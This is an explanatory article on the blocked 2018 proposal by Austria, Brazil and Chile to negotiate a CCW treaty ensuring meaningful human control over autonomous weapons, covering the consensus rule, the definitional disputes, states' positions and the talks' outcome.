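# Austria, Brazil and Chile's blocked 2018 proposal to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons

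## The forum, its consensus rule and the talks before August 2018

In August 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed that states begin negotiating a treaty to keep meaningful human control over autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. They proposed this in Geneva, at a meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of arms. The meeting worked by consensus, so a proposal failed if any participating state formally objected. The United States, Russia and a few others refused, and the talks continued without any instruction to draft a treaty. States kept raising the question in the CCW, up to its review conference of November 2026.

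### The Convention and its protocols

Governments negotiated the CCW in 1979 and 1980, and it entered into force in 1983. Its main text sets out who can join, which conflicts the rules apply to and how the parties can change them. The rules on weapons are in separate protocols, each of which takes effect six months after twenty states have accepted it. A state that joins the CCW must accept at least two protocols. It can therefore decline a new protocol and remain a High Contracting Party, the CCW's term for a member state.

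The three original protocols dealt with weapons that injure by fragments X-rays cannot detect, with landmines and booby-traps, and with incendiary weapons. The parties later added one on blinding lasers and one on explosive remnants of war. According to the short history that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published with the treaty text in *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2005), the parties adopted the protocol on explosive remnants in 2003 after two years of work by government experts. A treaty on autonomous weapons could have taken much the same path, with an expert group drafting it and the parties adopting it.

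The blinding-laser protocol of 1995 is the closest precedent for autonomous weapons, because states agreed on it before armies had put the weapon to wide use. It bans the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently. In the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016), the parties welcomed the absence of any confirmed use of such a weapon. The comparison is limited because a blinding laser is a device with one characteristic effect, while autonomy is a property that engineers can add to a missile, a gun turret or a submarine. Some weapons already in service have considerable autonomy.

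States took autonomous weapons to the CCW partly because its parties can address emerging weapons and negotiate new protocols. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), describes this as a distinctive feature of the treaty. Another reason was that the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, France and the United Kingdom are all parties, so a protocol agreed there would have the consent of the states most able to build the weapons. Membership also gave those states a say in whether to draft a protocol at all.

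### From informal meetings to the Group

In 2013 the annual meeting of the parties asked its chair to convene an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. Three such meetings followed, in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Their chairs reported under their own responsibility, so governments did not have to agree to the reports.

Review Conferences take place about every five years and can set new mandates. The fifth, in December 2016, made the talks formal by establishing a Group of Governmental Experts (the Group), and named Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India as its chair. All High Contracting Parties are members of the Group, and UNODA's *Meetings of the Group of Governmental Experts* adds that other states, international organisations, civil society and academics may attend. The conference planned two sessions for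 2017 and made the earliest dates conditional on funding, but the Group met only once that year, in November.

At their annual meeting later that month, the parties gave the Group ten more days of meetings in 2018 and kept Gill as chair. The agenda had four parts: how to characterise the weapons, what role humans should play in the use of lethal force, what military uses the technology might have, and what options there were for dealing with the risks. The Group was to consider those options "without prejudging policy outcomes".

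That is a discussion mandate. The Group was to explore options, and delegates could argue for a treaty, but it had no duty to draft one. A negotiating mandate would instruct the Group to negotiate the text of an agreement. A reluctant state could still block the final text under the consensus rule, and a finished protocol would bind only the states that chose to join it. But the argument would shift from whether to write rules to what the rules should be, so a government that saw no need for new law had reason to resist the negotiating mandate itself.

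### What the states were arguing about

UN documents call the weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS), but in 2018 the parties had not agreed on a definition. The UNODA summary of that April's discussions lists several competing descriptions. One is a system that is under no human control after activation and is not subordinate to the chain of command. Another requires a machine that can understand higher-level intent and choose its own course of action. A third requires a system that keeps learning by itself after launch. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), which covers the April and August meetings, includes the simplest description, a system that can select and attack targets without human intervention.

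The choice between these definitions decides whether a treaty would cover weapons that armies already have. One delegation presented an anti-tank artillery weapon that had been in service for fifteen years and had passed legal reviews in two states. Its operator chooses only the target area. The shell releases two munitions, each with heat and radar sensors that scan an area 200 metres across. Each munition attacks a target if it detects one and otherwise destroys itself. Nobody can call the munitions back after release. The weapon is autonomous under the simplest definition, but it falls far short of the definition that requires an understanding of higher-level intent, and a ban based on that definition could leave out every weapon now in service. The presenter argued that the weapon showed a benefit of autonomy, because its precision gave it a smaller footprint than a conventional explosive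 warhead.

Many delegations tried to avoid the problem by considering what a machine does rather than how sophisticated it is. The critical functions of a weapon are selecting a target and attacking it. A drone may navigate by itself for hours while a person picks every target, whereas a much simpler device may fire at whatever triggers its sensor. Rules about critical functions would cover the simpler device but not the drone's navigation.

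Meaningful human control is the requirement that people keep real, informed control over the use of force. In 2018 delegations had not settled its content or its wording. Gill's list of terms for further discussion had six qualifiers, including "meaningful", "appropriate" and "sufficient", and eight nouns, including "control", "judgment" and "involvement". The different terms reflected real disagreements. Some delegations pointed out that humans already exert control when they design, test and review a weapon, and preferred to think of control as spread over the weapon's whole life. The anti-tank munition could meet that standard. It would fail the standard other delegations wanted, which required control at the moment of use by an operator who knows how the weapon behaves, has reliable information about the situation, and can override the machine at least while it selects and engages a target.

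The underlying dispute was about international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, which obliges attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid disproportionate harm. Everyone accepted that IHL applied to autonomous weapons. Many delegations thought that complying with it required human control over weapons, particularly over their critical functions. Others saw difficulties in the notion of human control, and some thought the existing law, properly applied, was enough to keep humans involved.

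### How the consensus rule works

The articles of the Convention do not contain the word "consensus", although people often describe it as a requirement of the treaty. The explicit rule for 2018 came from the parties' decision of November 2017, under which the Group "shall conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus". The same decision applied the Review Conference's rules of procedure to the Group, with the necessary changes, and in April 2018 the Group confirmed the version of those rules that the 2016 conference had adopted. Such rules may add little about consensus. In an earlier version, the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006), Rule 34 directs the conference to take decisions in accordance with Article 8 of the Convention, which does not mention consensus. The parties could in principle have written a different rule into the Group's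 mandate, but they also settle mandates by consensus, so any state that wanted to keep the rule could block a change.

Consensus in this setting means that no state formally objects. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026) explains that this is less demanding than unanimity, because a state can dislike parts of a text and put its reservations on record while still letting the text pass. Silence counts as acceptance. To block a text, a delegation has to object formally, which it can do by asking for a vote, and the objection holds however many states support the text. At the final conference on the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013, North Korea, Iran and Syria objected to the draft, and delegates debated whether overwhelming support might still amount to consensus. The president ruled that it did not. Supporters then took the text to the UN General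 Assembly, which can decide by vote, and the Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

A proposal had to pass two stages in the same year, and a state could object at either. The Group first adopted its report, including any recommendation about its future work, by consensus. The report then went to the annual November meeting of the High Contracting Parties, which set the Group's mandate for the following year and by long practice also decided by consensus. If the Group could not agree on an idea, the chair could still describe it in a summary attached to the report under his own responsibility. A proposal could therefore appear in an official UN document without the Group having recommended it, and its sponsors could raise it again in November before largely the same governments.

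The arrangement put more pressure on supporters of a treaty than on its opponents. The Group needed a new mandate each year to keep meeting. Supporters could have blocked a mandate they found too weak, but that would probably have ended the talks. A state content with no treaty had much less to lose from a deadlock. The number of states that objected openly is also a poor measure of resistance. Writing about the Conference on Disarmament, another Geneva body that decides by consensus, Ebo and Prizeman observe that states can "hide behind" the one delegation that breaks consensus, so that opposition looks more isolated than it is.

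### The majority route under Article 8

The Convention contains one procedure that a single objection cannot stop at the outset. Under Article 8(2), any High Contracting Party may propose a protocol on a category of conventional weapons that the existing protocols do not cover. It sends the proposal to the UN Secretary-General, the treaty's depositary, who notifies all the parties and asks whether they want a conference to consider it. If a majority of at least eighteen parties agrees, the Secretary-General must promptly convene the conference and invite all states, including those outside the CCW.

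The Convention had 125 parties at the end of 2018, so a majority was 63. On the usual reading, the rule requires a majority of all parties, not only of those that reply, so an unanswered letter has the same effect as a refusal. The minimum of eighteen had long been irrelevant, because it exceeds a majority only when the treaty has 33 parties or fewer.

Adopting a protocol is harder than convening a conference. Article 8(2)(b) provides that the conference may agree, with the full participation of all states represented, on additional protocols, which "shall be adopted in the same manner as this Convention". The voting rule therefore depends on how the Convention was adopted in 1980. The United Nations' *Final Report of the Conference to the General Assembly* (1980) records that the negotiating conference adopted the Convention and its first three protocols on 10 October of that year. Schindler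 and Toman write in a historical note, reproduced on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu, that it did so by consensus.

The natural reading is that a protocol from an Article 8 conference would also need consensus. The United States and Russia could attend and object, as could states that had never joined the CCW. A lawyer might argue that "manner" refers only to adoption at a diplomatic conference under rules the conference sets for itself, so the participants could provide for a vote. The wording permits that argument, but anyone making it would have to explain why the practice of 1980 should not apply.

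The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots still recommends the procedure. Its paper *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) presents Article 8 as an option if states cannot agree on a negotiating mandate by consensus, and puts the majority at 65 for the larger membership of 2026. The paper is right that the procedure could launch negotiations, but it would not remove the likely veto at the end of them. States that wanted to escape the veto had to negotiate outside the CCW, as some had done over cluster munitions after 2006.

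### Positions in April 2018

Eighty-four countries attended the Group's first session of 2018, from 9 to 13 April. Austria called for a ban on autonomous weapons for the first time. With other states, it also proposed that the parties agree in November on a negotiating mandate, according to *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018). Mary Wareham, who wrote as an advocate and coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, saw "significant convergence" at the session on the urgent need to negotiate new law. In Gill's summary of the year's discussions, some delegations favoured new binding rules, others were satisfied with existing law, and others wanted to understand the subject better before choosing an option. France and Germany had suggested a political declaration, a public statement of commitments without legal force.

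The papers governments submitted for April show the same range of views. The United States wrote about the humanitarian benefits of the technology, and Russia wrote about a working definition. Gill's summary also records, without naming the speakers, the view that the lack of working samples and of a common definition was the main obstacle to further work. Anyone who held that view would have considered it premature to negotiate a treaty in 2019.

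China's delegation supported a new protocol to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons, which made China the only one of the largest military powers to favour any new prohibition. The ban would not cover developing or producing them. Restricting only use has precedents in the CCW, whose full title refers to restrictions "on the use" of weapons, though even the blinding-laser protocol covers transfers as well. A state could obey such a ban while building and stockpiling the weapons, and its rivals would have to plan for the possibility that it would later use them. China's position paper also described the weapons very narrowly, as systems that, among other things, operate without human control throughout a task and cannot be stopped once started. Few armies would want such a weapon. China could therefore support a ban without giving up much, and its support was of limited use to Austria,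 which wanted the parties to open negotiations in November. The Group had one more week of meetings, from 27 to 31 August, in which to recommend that they do so.

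## What the three states proposed, and their case for it

Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed in one sentence that the parties' November meeting establish an expert group on LAWS "to negotiate a legally-binding instrument to ensure meaningful human control over critical functions". Gill reproduced the sentence in his summary of the year's discussions, which the United Nations published as an annex to the Group's 2018 report.

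### The wording and the date

The High Contracting Parties would decide at their annual meeting on 21 to 23 November. The negotiating body would be an "open-ended" Group of Governmental Experts. In UN usage, "open-ended" means that any interested state may take part and does not refer to how long the group lasts. The existing Group was already open-ended, so the main change would be to its task.

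The three states proposed a legally binding instrument, which excluded the political declaration that France and Germany favoured. They did not specify a protocol to the CCW, although a CCW body would naturally produce one. Wareham describes the instrument that Austria and others had sought in April as a "protocol or treaty". The instrument would cover the critical functions, so it would not restrict a drone's ability to navigate by itself.

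Gill's annex to the Group's report contains the sponsors' full wording, including "meaningful", but the conclusions that the Group adopted by consensus describe the same proposal as one to ensure "human control", with no qualifier. In a statement to the Group that April, Human Rights Watch (2018), an advocacy organisation that co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, explained that some states added such a word to emphasise that control should not be illusory. Control would be illusory if, for example, an operator approved every target a machine suggested without the time or information to judge it.

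The three states had submitted the proposal by Wednesday 29 August 2018. In that day's debate, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) named "Brazil-Austria-Chile" among those calling for negotiations, and Human Rights Watch endorsed a mandate in almost the same words as the sponsors' text. The paper may have circulated a few days earlier. UNODA's online list dates it 8 April 2018, but gives the same date for papers from both of that year's sessions.

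The paper has two document numbers. In the same list it is CCW/GGE.2/2018/WP.7, in a series that restarts at one for the August session. In the Group's report it has the same title and sponsors but is numbered CCW/GGE.1/2018/WP.14, in a series that continues from April's seven papers. The prefix matters when searching for the document, because CCW/GGE.1/2018/WP.7 is China's position paper.

### A ban or a duty of control

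The sentence does not define an autonomous weapon or meaningful control, and it includes no way for states to check one another's compliance. It also has no deadline or timetable, whereas Human Rights Watch wanted at least four weeks of talks in 2019 so that negotiators could finish within a year. Verification would have been hard under any wording, because two weapons that look identical can differ in their software alone. Even the idea of outside checks on national weapons reviews had raised concerns in the Group about interference in states' affairs.

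The sponsors also left open what kind of rule the treaty would contain. Gill's summary mentions a comprehensive ban, narrower prohibitions and restrictions like those in the existing protocols, and a positive requirement to maintain human control. The proposal's wording fits the positive requirement best. Brazil presented it that way at the UN General Assembly later in 2018, when its delegation spoke of a legally binding positive obligation, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *UN head calls for a ban*. But all three sponsors had also called for a ban, which Wareham dates to April 2016 for Chile, November 2017 for Brazil and April 2018 for Austria.

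To ban a class of weapon, negotiators have to define the class, and states comply by avoiding those weapons. A duty of control applies to how weapons are used, so negotiators have to define control, and the same weapon can be lawful in one place and unlawful in another. Using a gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles might satisfy the duty on a warship in the open sea, with an officer watching the radar and no civilians nearby, but breach it at a checkpoint in a town. Unless the treaty also covered development and production, states could go on building weapons that they could not lawfully use.

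On 9 April Human Rights Watch (2018) called a duty of human control and a ban "two sides of the same coin", provided the control was truly meaningful. In August it repeated that requiring control was effectively the same as prohibiting weapons that lacked it. That is true of use, because if every attack needs human control, nobody may attack with a weapon that excludes it. But the same requirement would not necessarily prohibit producing or stockpiling such weapons. Human Rights Watch ended its August statement by asking for both a guarantee of control and a prohibition on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons.

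The answer also depends on what LAWS means. If the term covers only weapons outside human control, nobody can ensure human control over them, and the mandate makes sense only as a route to a ban. But in *A call for more engaged technologists, and dialogue instead of monologues*, Surber (2018) writes that a majority of governments regarded a LAWS as a weapon over which people keep some control. Under that definition, a duty of control is coherent. Surber was an adviser to the ICT4Peace Foundation, which attended the session.

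Wording about human control probably also appealed to the three states for tactical reasons. They wanted a ban, but fewer than thirty states had called for one, while virtually every delegation accepted that humans should keep some control over the use of force.

### The anti-tank munition as a test case

Much depended on the word "meaningful", as one delegation's presentation to the Group shows. It described an anti-tank artillery shell whose two munitions nobody can stop after release. The delegation was almost certainly Sweden's. Surber cites a Swedish contribution entitled "Sensor-fuzed munition: An autonomous weapon?", and Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) records that Sweden presented its national experience on 28 August.

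It is unclear whether a treaty on the proposed terms would forbid this shell. The shell is within scope under the simplest definition of an autonomous weapon, but the gunner still decides a good deal, including whether and when to fire, and over which piece of ground.

Gill's summary contains more than one possible test. Some delegates held that humans must make the concrete decisions about "when and where" to use force. The gunner makes both decisions, so the shell passes. The shell fails the stricter standard that an operator must be able to override the weapon during an attack. It would also fail a rule that a person must approve each target, because the gunner may never see the tank that the munition hits. Another delegation presented a defensive system against rockets and mortars, which would do better on the override test because its operator can intervene.

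Both tests cause problems if negotiators apply them strictly. Nobody can recall an ordinary artillery shell either, so a bare requirement of recall would catch weapons that no one considers autonomous. An ordinary shell differs in that the gunner fixes the point where it lands, whereas the anti-tank munition selects among the vehicles it detects. A test satisfied by the choice of area needs a limit. If a search area 200 metres across is acceptable, negotiators would have to explain why one 20 kilometres across, or a search lasting all day, is not.

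A treaty could deal with this by limiting the area, the duration and the types of target. It might then allow firing the shell at an armoured column in a desert, but not at a road where buses travelled among the tanks. The proposal permitted such limits but did not require them. The shell was already in service, so its owners had a practical reason to ask what "meaningful" meant before they agreed to negotiate. Wareham answered that negotiations were the best place to settle such differences.

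### The cluster munitions precedent

The proposal closely resembles one that Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden made in October 2006 about cluster munitions, weapons that scatter small bomblets over a wide area. Those six asked the CCW's third Review Conference to establish an open-ended expert group to negotiate a binding instrument. Human Rights Watch's *Proposal for a Mandate to Negotiate a Legally-Binding Instrument* (2006) reproduces their text, and the titles of the two proposals begin with the same twelve words. Austria sponsored both, and Chile was among the twenty other states that formally supported the 2006 proposal. The 2018 drafters may have copied the earlier text, or both groups may have used a standard CCW formula.

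The 2006 text called for an instrument to address "the humanitarian concerns posed by cluster munitions" without specifying a remedy, whereas the 2018 sponsors put the remedy, human control, into the mandate itself. This would have given negotiators a clearer goal, but the parties would have had to accept a disputed concept before the talks began.

The 2006 proposal failed because the Review Conference could not reach consensus on it. The United States and Russia were among the states that refused a negotiating mandate, and the conference agreed only to more expert discussions. Norway then announced that it would host talks outside the CCW. In Oslo in February 2007, a group of states committed to concluding a treaty by the end of 2008. After more conferences in Lima, Vienna and Wellington, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin in May 2008, and it opened for signature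 that December. The Dublin conference could have decided by a two-thirds vote, so no single government could block the text.

The treaty bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China did not join it, and neither did Brazil, which produced such weapons. The negotiators exempted munitions with fewer than ten submunitions, if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to find and attack a single target, and can destroy and deactivate itself electronically. The exemption covers sensor-fuzed anti-tank shells. A treaty on human control would have to examine the sensors that seek out a single vehicle, which made these shells acceptable in 2008.

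Austria still valued the precedent of the cluster munitions treaty. At the annual meeting of the treaty's parties, which began on 3 September 2018, two days after the Group's session ended, Austria (2018) said it was proud to have been among the first to advocate a prohibition. Sweden and Ireland had sponsored the 2006 proposal on cluster munitions with Austria, and Germany had supported it, but in August 2018 *New law needed now* (Acheson, 2018) listed all three among the states that appeared to prefer a political declaration to a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. Ray Acheson wrote for Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that favours a ban.

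### The sponsors' reasons

The paper's title refers to "legal, humanitarian and ethical concerns". The sponsors' clearest shared argument was about timing. Boulanin, Davis and Verbruggen report in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and lethal autonomous weapon systems* that Austria, Brazil, Chile and Cuba in particular wanted a stronger mandate for 2019, because they thought the CCW would fall behind the technology unless formal negotiations started. A preventive treaty loses much of its purpose once armies have bought the weapons and built their plans around them. The argument is weaker for systems already in service, such as the anti-tank shell, because states must then decide which existing practices to keep.

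Brazil also appealed to the CCW's reputation, saying in the August debate that the world was watching and had high expectations of a strong, concrete outcome, according to Human Rights Watch. In April, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 6, No. 2*, Brazil had described distinct groups of states forming, one of which supported a binding instrument. For the August session it submitted a separate working paper, *Areas of Convergence on LAWS*. Common ground was useful to Brazil, which wanted to move from discussion to drafting, because negotiators could start with the shared principle of human control and argue about its content. The convergence was shallow, however, since delegations still disagreed about what that control required.

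Chile had supported a ban the longest of the three. All three states spoke on the policy options on 29 August, and according to Boulanin and colleagues, Chile shared Austria and Brazil's concern about the pace of technology.

The legal concern was that a commander might be unable to make the judgments that IHL requires. Knut Dörmann, the ICRC's chief legal officer, raised this with the Group on the opening day of the August session. By Surber's account, he argued that if a machine can start an attack itself, the place, time and nature of the attack become uncertain, and there is a significant risk that the attack will break the rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution. Christopher Korpela, an American army officer on the same panel, replied in effect that autonomy helps forces cope with uncertainty and make decisions faster and more accurately than humans can. Both could be right,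 because a machine might identify tanks more reliably than a human crew and still attack at a moment its commander did not foresee.

Austria connected the legal and ethical concerns through the Martens clause, a provision of IHL that also appears in the CCW's preamble. Where no specific treaty rule exists, the clause protects people under the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. At the Group's next meeting, in March 2019, Austria (2019) welcomed the new chair's attention to IHL, including this clause. Human Rights Watch had set out the argument in full in August 2018, arguing that the clause applied because no treaty dealt specifically with autonomous weapons. It said that machines without compassion or any sense of the value of life could not meet the principles of humanity, and that the statements of governments, scientists and religious leaders showed that the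 public conscience favoured human control.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Martens clause can prohibit a weapon by itself or only guides the interpretation of other rules. If it only guides interpretation, it gives states a reason to negotiate a new rule but does not itself ban the weapon. Surber also challenged the ethical premise, pointing out that compassion and empathy are hardly a soldier's main concern when killing another soldier. Her objection is strongest for combat between soldiers and weaker where a soldier might hold fire because someone is surrendering or turns out to be a civilian.

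### Who supported negotiations

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Majority call to negotiate a new treaty* reports that 88 states took part in the August session and that a majority proposed starting negotiations in 2019. The number most often cited for that year, 28, is less than a third of the participants, but it measures something different from the reported majority.

The 28 are the states that had called for a ban. Wareham listed 26 of them in May 2018, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities 2018* (2021) gives 28 by the end of the year, after El Salvador and Morocco joined. Wareham also counted at least 32 states in May that wanted new law of some kind, adding Kazakhstan, the Philippines, Sierra Leone, South Africa, Sri Lanka and Zambia to the 26. Other writers merged the two categories. Surber's list of states demanding a binding instrument is identical to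 Wareham's list of those seeking a ban, and Boulanin and colleagues use 28 for both. They add that only 25 of the 28 were parties to the CCW. Egypt, Ghana and Zimbabwe were not, so they had no say in the parties' November decision.

A majority of 88 is 45, well above the 32 on Wareham's list. Campaigners reached a majority by including statements made on behalf of blocs, and Human Rights Watch explicitly cited "national and regional group statements". On 29 August Venezuela spoke for the Non-Aligned Movement, a grouping of about 120 mostly developing countries, and Benin spoke for the African Group. Both blocs wanted a binding instrument. Group statements are weaker evidence of support than national ones, because a government may let a group position pass without being ready to act on it. India belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement but is not on Wareham's list. Wareham recognised the difference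 and invited states to confirm the group positions in their own names.

Support for a treaty in general did not always mean support for this mandate. China was one of the 28, but it favoured a ban on use, which was narrower than a duty to control critical functions. Sri Lanka was on Wareham's May list of states wanting new law, but in August Acheson placed it among those apparently leaning towards a political declaration. According to Acheson, the states that firmly demanded a negotiating mandate on 29 August were Austria, Brazil, Mexico and the members of the two blocs, many of which also spoke individually. In April, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States had explicitly rejected negotiations on new law, and any one of them could block the mandate.

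## How the proposal failed, August to November 2018

The Group never voted on the proposal. At the end of its August session it adopted by consensus a report whose only recommendation was ten more days of talks in 2019 under the existing discussion mandate. In November the parties renewed that mandate and, at Russia's insistence, cut the ten days to seven.

### The options on 29 August

The session opened on Monday 27 August, and delegates spent two days on definitions and human control before turning to policy. They were closer on human control than the dispute over a treaty suggests. Acheson (2018) reported in *Human control for human rights* that Japan would accept a machine that selected targets as long as a person initiated the attack, while other states wanted human control over both steps. The Swiss delegation said that most states accepted a duty of control and that the question for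 them was how to define it.

On Wednesday more than thirty states spoke about whether to negotiate a treaty, issue a political declaration, improve how they applied existing law, or leave things as they were.

France and Germany had proposed the political declaration in 2017, in which governments would affirm that humans should make the final decisions on the use of force and keep control over autonomous weapons. A code of conduct and some means of reviewing new technology could follow. According to Boulanin and colleagues, the two governments thought a declaration would send a strong political signal, leave time for more detailed work, and be acceptable to both supporters and opponents of a treaty. Acheson listed ten other states, most of them European, that seemed to favour the declaration. Some delegations saw it as a step towards a new protocol.

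A declaration within the CCW still needed consensus, and the United States and Russia opposed it as well. Acheson therefore asked what its supporters expected to gain from a weaker text that the same two states would block. That is a good objection to a declaration within the CCW, but willing governments could have published one outside it, though they could also have negotiated a treaty there.

Germany also suggested a smaller change, which kept the existing mandate's wording and added that the Group should meet "with a focus on exploring and agreeing options for an Outcome Document". Germany did not specify what kind of document, so supporters of a treaty and supporters of a declaration could both have accepted the phrase. Unlike the existing mandate, it would have given the Group a task to complete.

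### The opponents' arguments and the replies

The United States and Russia summed up their position as "apply and comply", meaning that states should accept that existing law covers autonomous weapons and obey it. Delegations that wanted the law applied better emphasized legal reviews, in which a state checks a new weapon before adopting it. Australia submitted a paper on its review process. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires these reviews, but only for states that have joined the protocol, which the United States and Israel have not. The United States reviews its weapons under its own policy. Delegates pointed out that few states publish their reviews, which makes the quality of the reviews hard for outsiders to judge.

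Ayman Sorour of the non-governmental organisation Protection replied that recent wars in Syria and Yemen had involved clear violations of the law, some by states that now called it sufficient. But a government that breaks existing law might break a new treaty too. The better reply was that IHL does not expressly mention human control. The ICRC held that IHL nonetheless requires the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks to make certain judgments themselves. If so, a treaty would spell out an existing duty and matter most for governments that interpret it loosely.

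The opponents' most practical argument was that states had not agreed on a definition. Surber records that Australia, Israel, South Korea and the United States wanted to keep talking because states had no common understanding of autonomous weapons, human control, or both. Russia insisted on its own definition. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* includes a Russian proposal on "fully-autonomous systems". Gill's summary has an entry for the same term, which covers unmanned equipment "other than ammunition" that works without any participation of an operator. If that entry is Russia's text, as seems likely, Russia's definition excluded the Swedish anti-tank shell, no matter how independently its munitions selected targets, as well as any system in which an operator played even a small part.

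Opponents wanted a definition agreed before negotiations began. Austria had said on Tuesday that negotiating was the best way to settle differences over human control and critical functions, and other delegations argued that policy should determine the definition, not the reverse. The cluster munitions negotiators had worked like that, deciding during the talks which munitions to exempt. The opponents' concern was still reasonable, because a government would have entered negotiations without knowing which of its weapons a treaty might cover, though it could have blocked the result. But because a definition also needed consensus, requiring one first let any opponent postpone talks indefinitely.

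Opponents also called negotiations "premature", which covered at least two claims: that the weapons did not exist yet, as the complaint about missing working samples implied, and that states did not understand the subject well enough to regulate it. The United States could hardly make the first claim, since its own papers drew on weapons already in service. Acheson replied that governments had also called bans on landmines and cluster munitions premature, and that waiting would defeat the purpose of a preventive treaty. Human Rights Watch added that states had been listing the problems for five years.

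The most ambitious argument was that autonomy could spare civilians. The United States made it in *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a working paper for the April session. The paper describes five ways to reduce harm: weapons that destroy or deactivate themselves, software that finds civilians in surveillance video, better forecasts of an attack's effects, automated selection and engagement of targets, and defensive systems that give troops under fire more time to decide. The United States concluded by urging states to encourage such innovation instead of trying to "stigmatize or ban" it. Christopher Korpela, the American officer on Monday's panel, said that if autonomy brought humanitarian benefits, using it would be more ethical than refusing to.

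A requirement for human control over critical functions would have allowed most of these uses. Software can deactivate a dud bomb, search video for civilians or estimate damage while a person still chooses every target. The American paper also cited the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which survived seven years of American raids until a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it, but an airman aimed the laser. The difficult cases for treaty supporters were a system that shoots down incoming rockets and shells, and the CBU-105, an American bomb whose submunitions search for armoured vehicles much as the Swedish ones do. The paper cited the exemption for such submunitions in the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

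On 29 August, Noel Sharkey of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, said there was "absolutely no evidence" that future technology would be able to comply with IHL (ICRAC 2018). His claim is too strong for a system that fires only at incoming shells. But the American examples do not show that future weapons in general will be able to comply, because recognising a tank in open country is much easier than telling a fighter from a farmer. Gautam Shroff of Tata Consultancy Services, on the same panel as Korpela, had warned that highly accurate deep-learning systems can still make glaring mistakes with great confidence.

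The United States did accept some human role. It said in its August paper, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), that the key issue is whether machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators, and that people should exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". A commander could meet that standard by releasing a well-tested weapon into a suitable area and letting it find its own targets, which a strict reading of meaningful human control would forbid.

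### Which states refused

Campaigners usually say Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States blocked the proposal. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots named these five because they strongly opposed a treaty, a political declaration and any other new measure. Many more states also declined a negotiating mandate.

Some states outside the five also did not support negotiating a treaty, and the United Kingdom is the clearest example. UNA-UK's *Minority of states block progress on regulating killer robots* reports that the British delegation supported the existing mandate and was not prepared to move to a negotiating one. UNA-UK, a British association that belonged to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, noted that Britain was less outspoken than it had been after the April session. Unlike the five, Britain was also open to discussing a political declaration. Japan preferred to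 continue the discussions, and France and Germany had their own alternative to a treaty. In April, about two dozen mostly European states had seen no immediate need for new law, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018).

Australia's position is less clear. On 30 August, Acheson placed it among the apparent supporters of a political declaration. On 4 September, *Mind the downward spiral* (Acheson, 2018) listed it among the five states that had blocked anything beyond a discussion mandate. Either Australia hardened its position during the drafting or Acheson misread that position in the first report.

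There was no vote, so there is no official list of the states that refused. Boulanin and colleagues name the same five states, but they cite Acheson, who favoured a ban. Surber's notes are better corroboration, because she criticised the campaigners' arguments and still identified the same five as holding out for more discussion or for their own definition. The list understates the resistance, because even if all five had relented, the sponsors would still have needed Britain, France and Japan to agree.

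### From the chair's draft to the final text

Gill circulated his draft conclusions on Wednesday evening, hours after the debate on options. In the draft, the Group recommended renewing its mandate for ten days in 2019. Gill had good reason to leave out a negotiating mandate, because the United States and Russia had already said they would reject one. But leaving it out meant that the sponsors needed consensus to add their proposal to the recommendation.

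Delegates spent most of Thursday on the rest of the draft. Acheson (2018) reported in *Effectuating our intention* that some delegations practically rewrote it, and that Gill had prolonged the discussion by introducing unfamiliar terms. One was a "technology lighthouse mechanism", which no delegation understood. The United States called the concept of meaningful human control "divisive". The meeting ran several hours late, and delegates reached the recommendations only in its last moments. Austria, Brazil, Chile and Cuba refused to accept a simple renewal, and the Chilean delegate said, "We need to work, with serious urgency, towards something."

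A compromise still seemed possible that night. Acheson expected a slightly stronger mandate, focused on specific outcomes, with the treaty, the political declaration and improved weapons reviews listed in an annex. This compromise was close to Germany's amendment, but it had failed by the end of Friday's session. The recommendation the Group adopted matches Germany's text except that it omits the phrase about an Outcome Document.

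Friday's talks ran eight hours over and ended between 1:10 and 1:15 on Saturday morning, 1 September. Much of Friday's argument was about a set of guiding principles that many delegations had not expected to negotiate. Acheson writes that they grew uneasy when they realised governments could later cite the principles to limit the discussion.

States disagreed particularly over the word "benefits". Australia had asked Gill to expand the draft's references to the possible benefits of autonomous weapons, while Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Cuba, Ecuador and Mexico objected to any such reference. In *'Killer robots' ban blocked by US and Russia at UN meeting* (Busby and Cuthbertson, 2018), Sharkey said that Cuba had been especially stubborn and that the other side finally settled for removing the word "risks". The published report only partly supports this account. The introduction to the principles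 mentions "potential challenges", but the later passage on policy options still refers to risks. The agreed conclusions do not mention benefits, which appear only in Gill's annexed summary.

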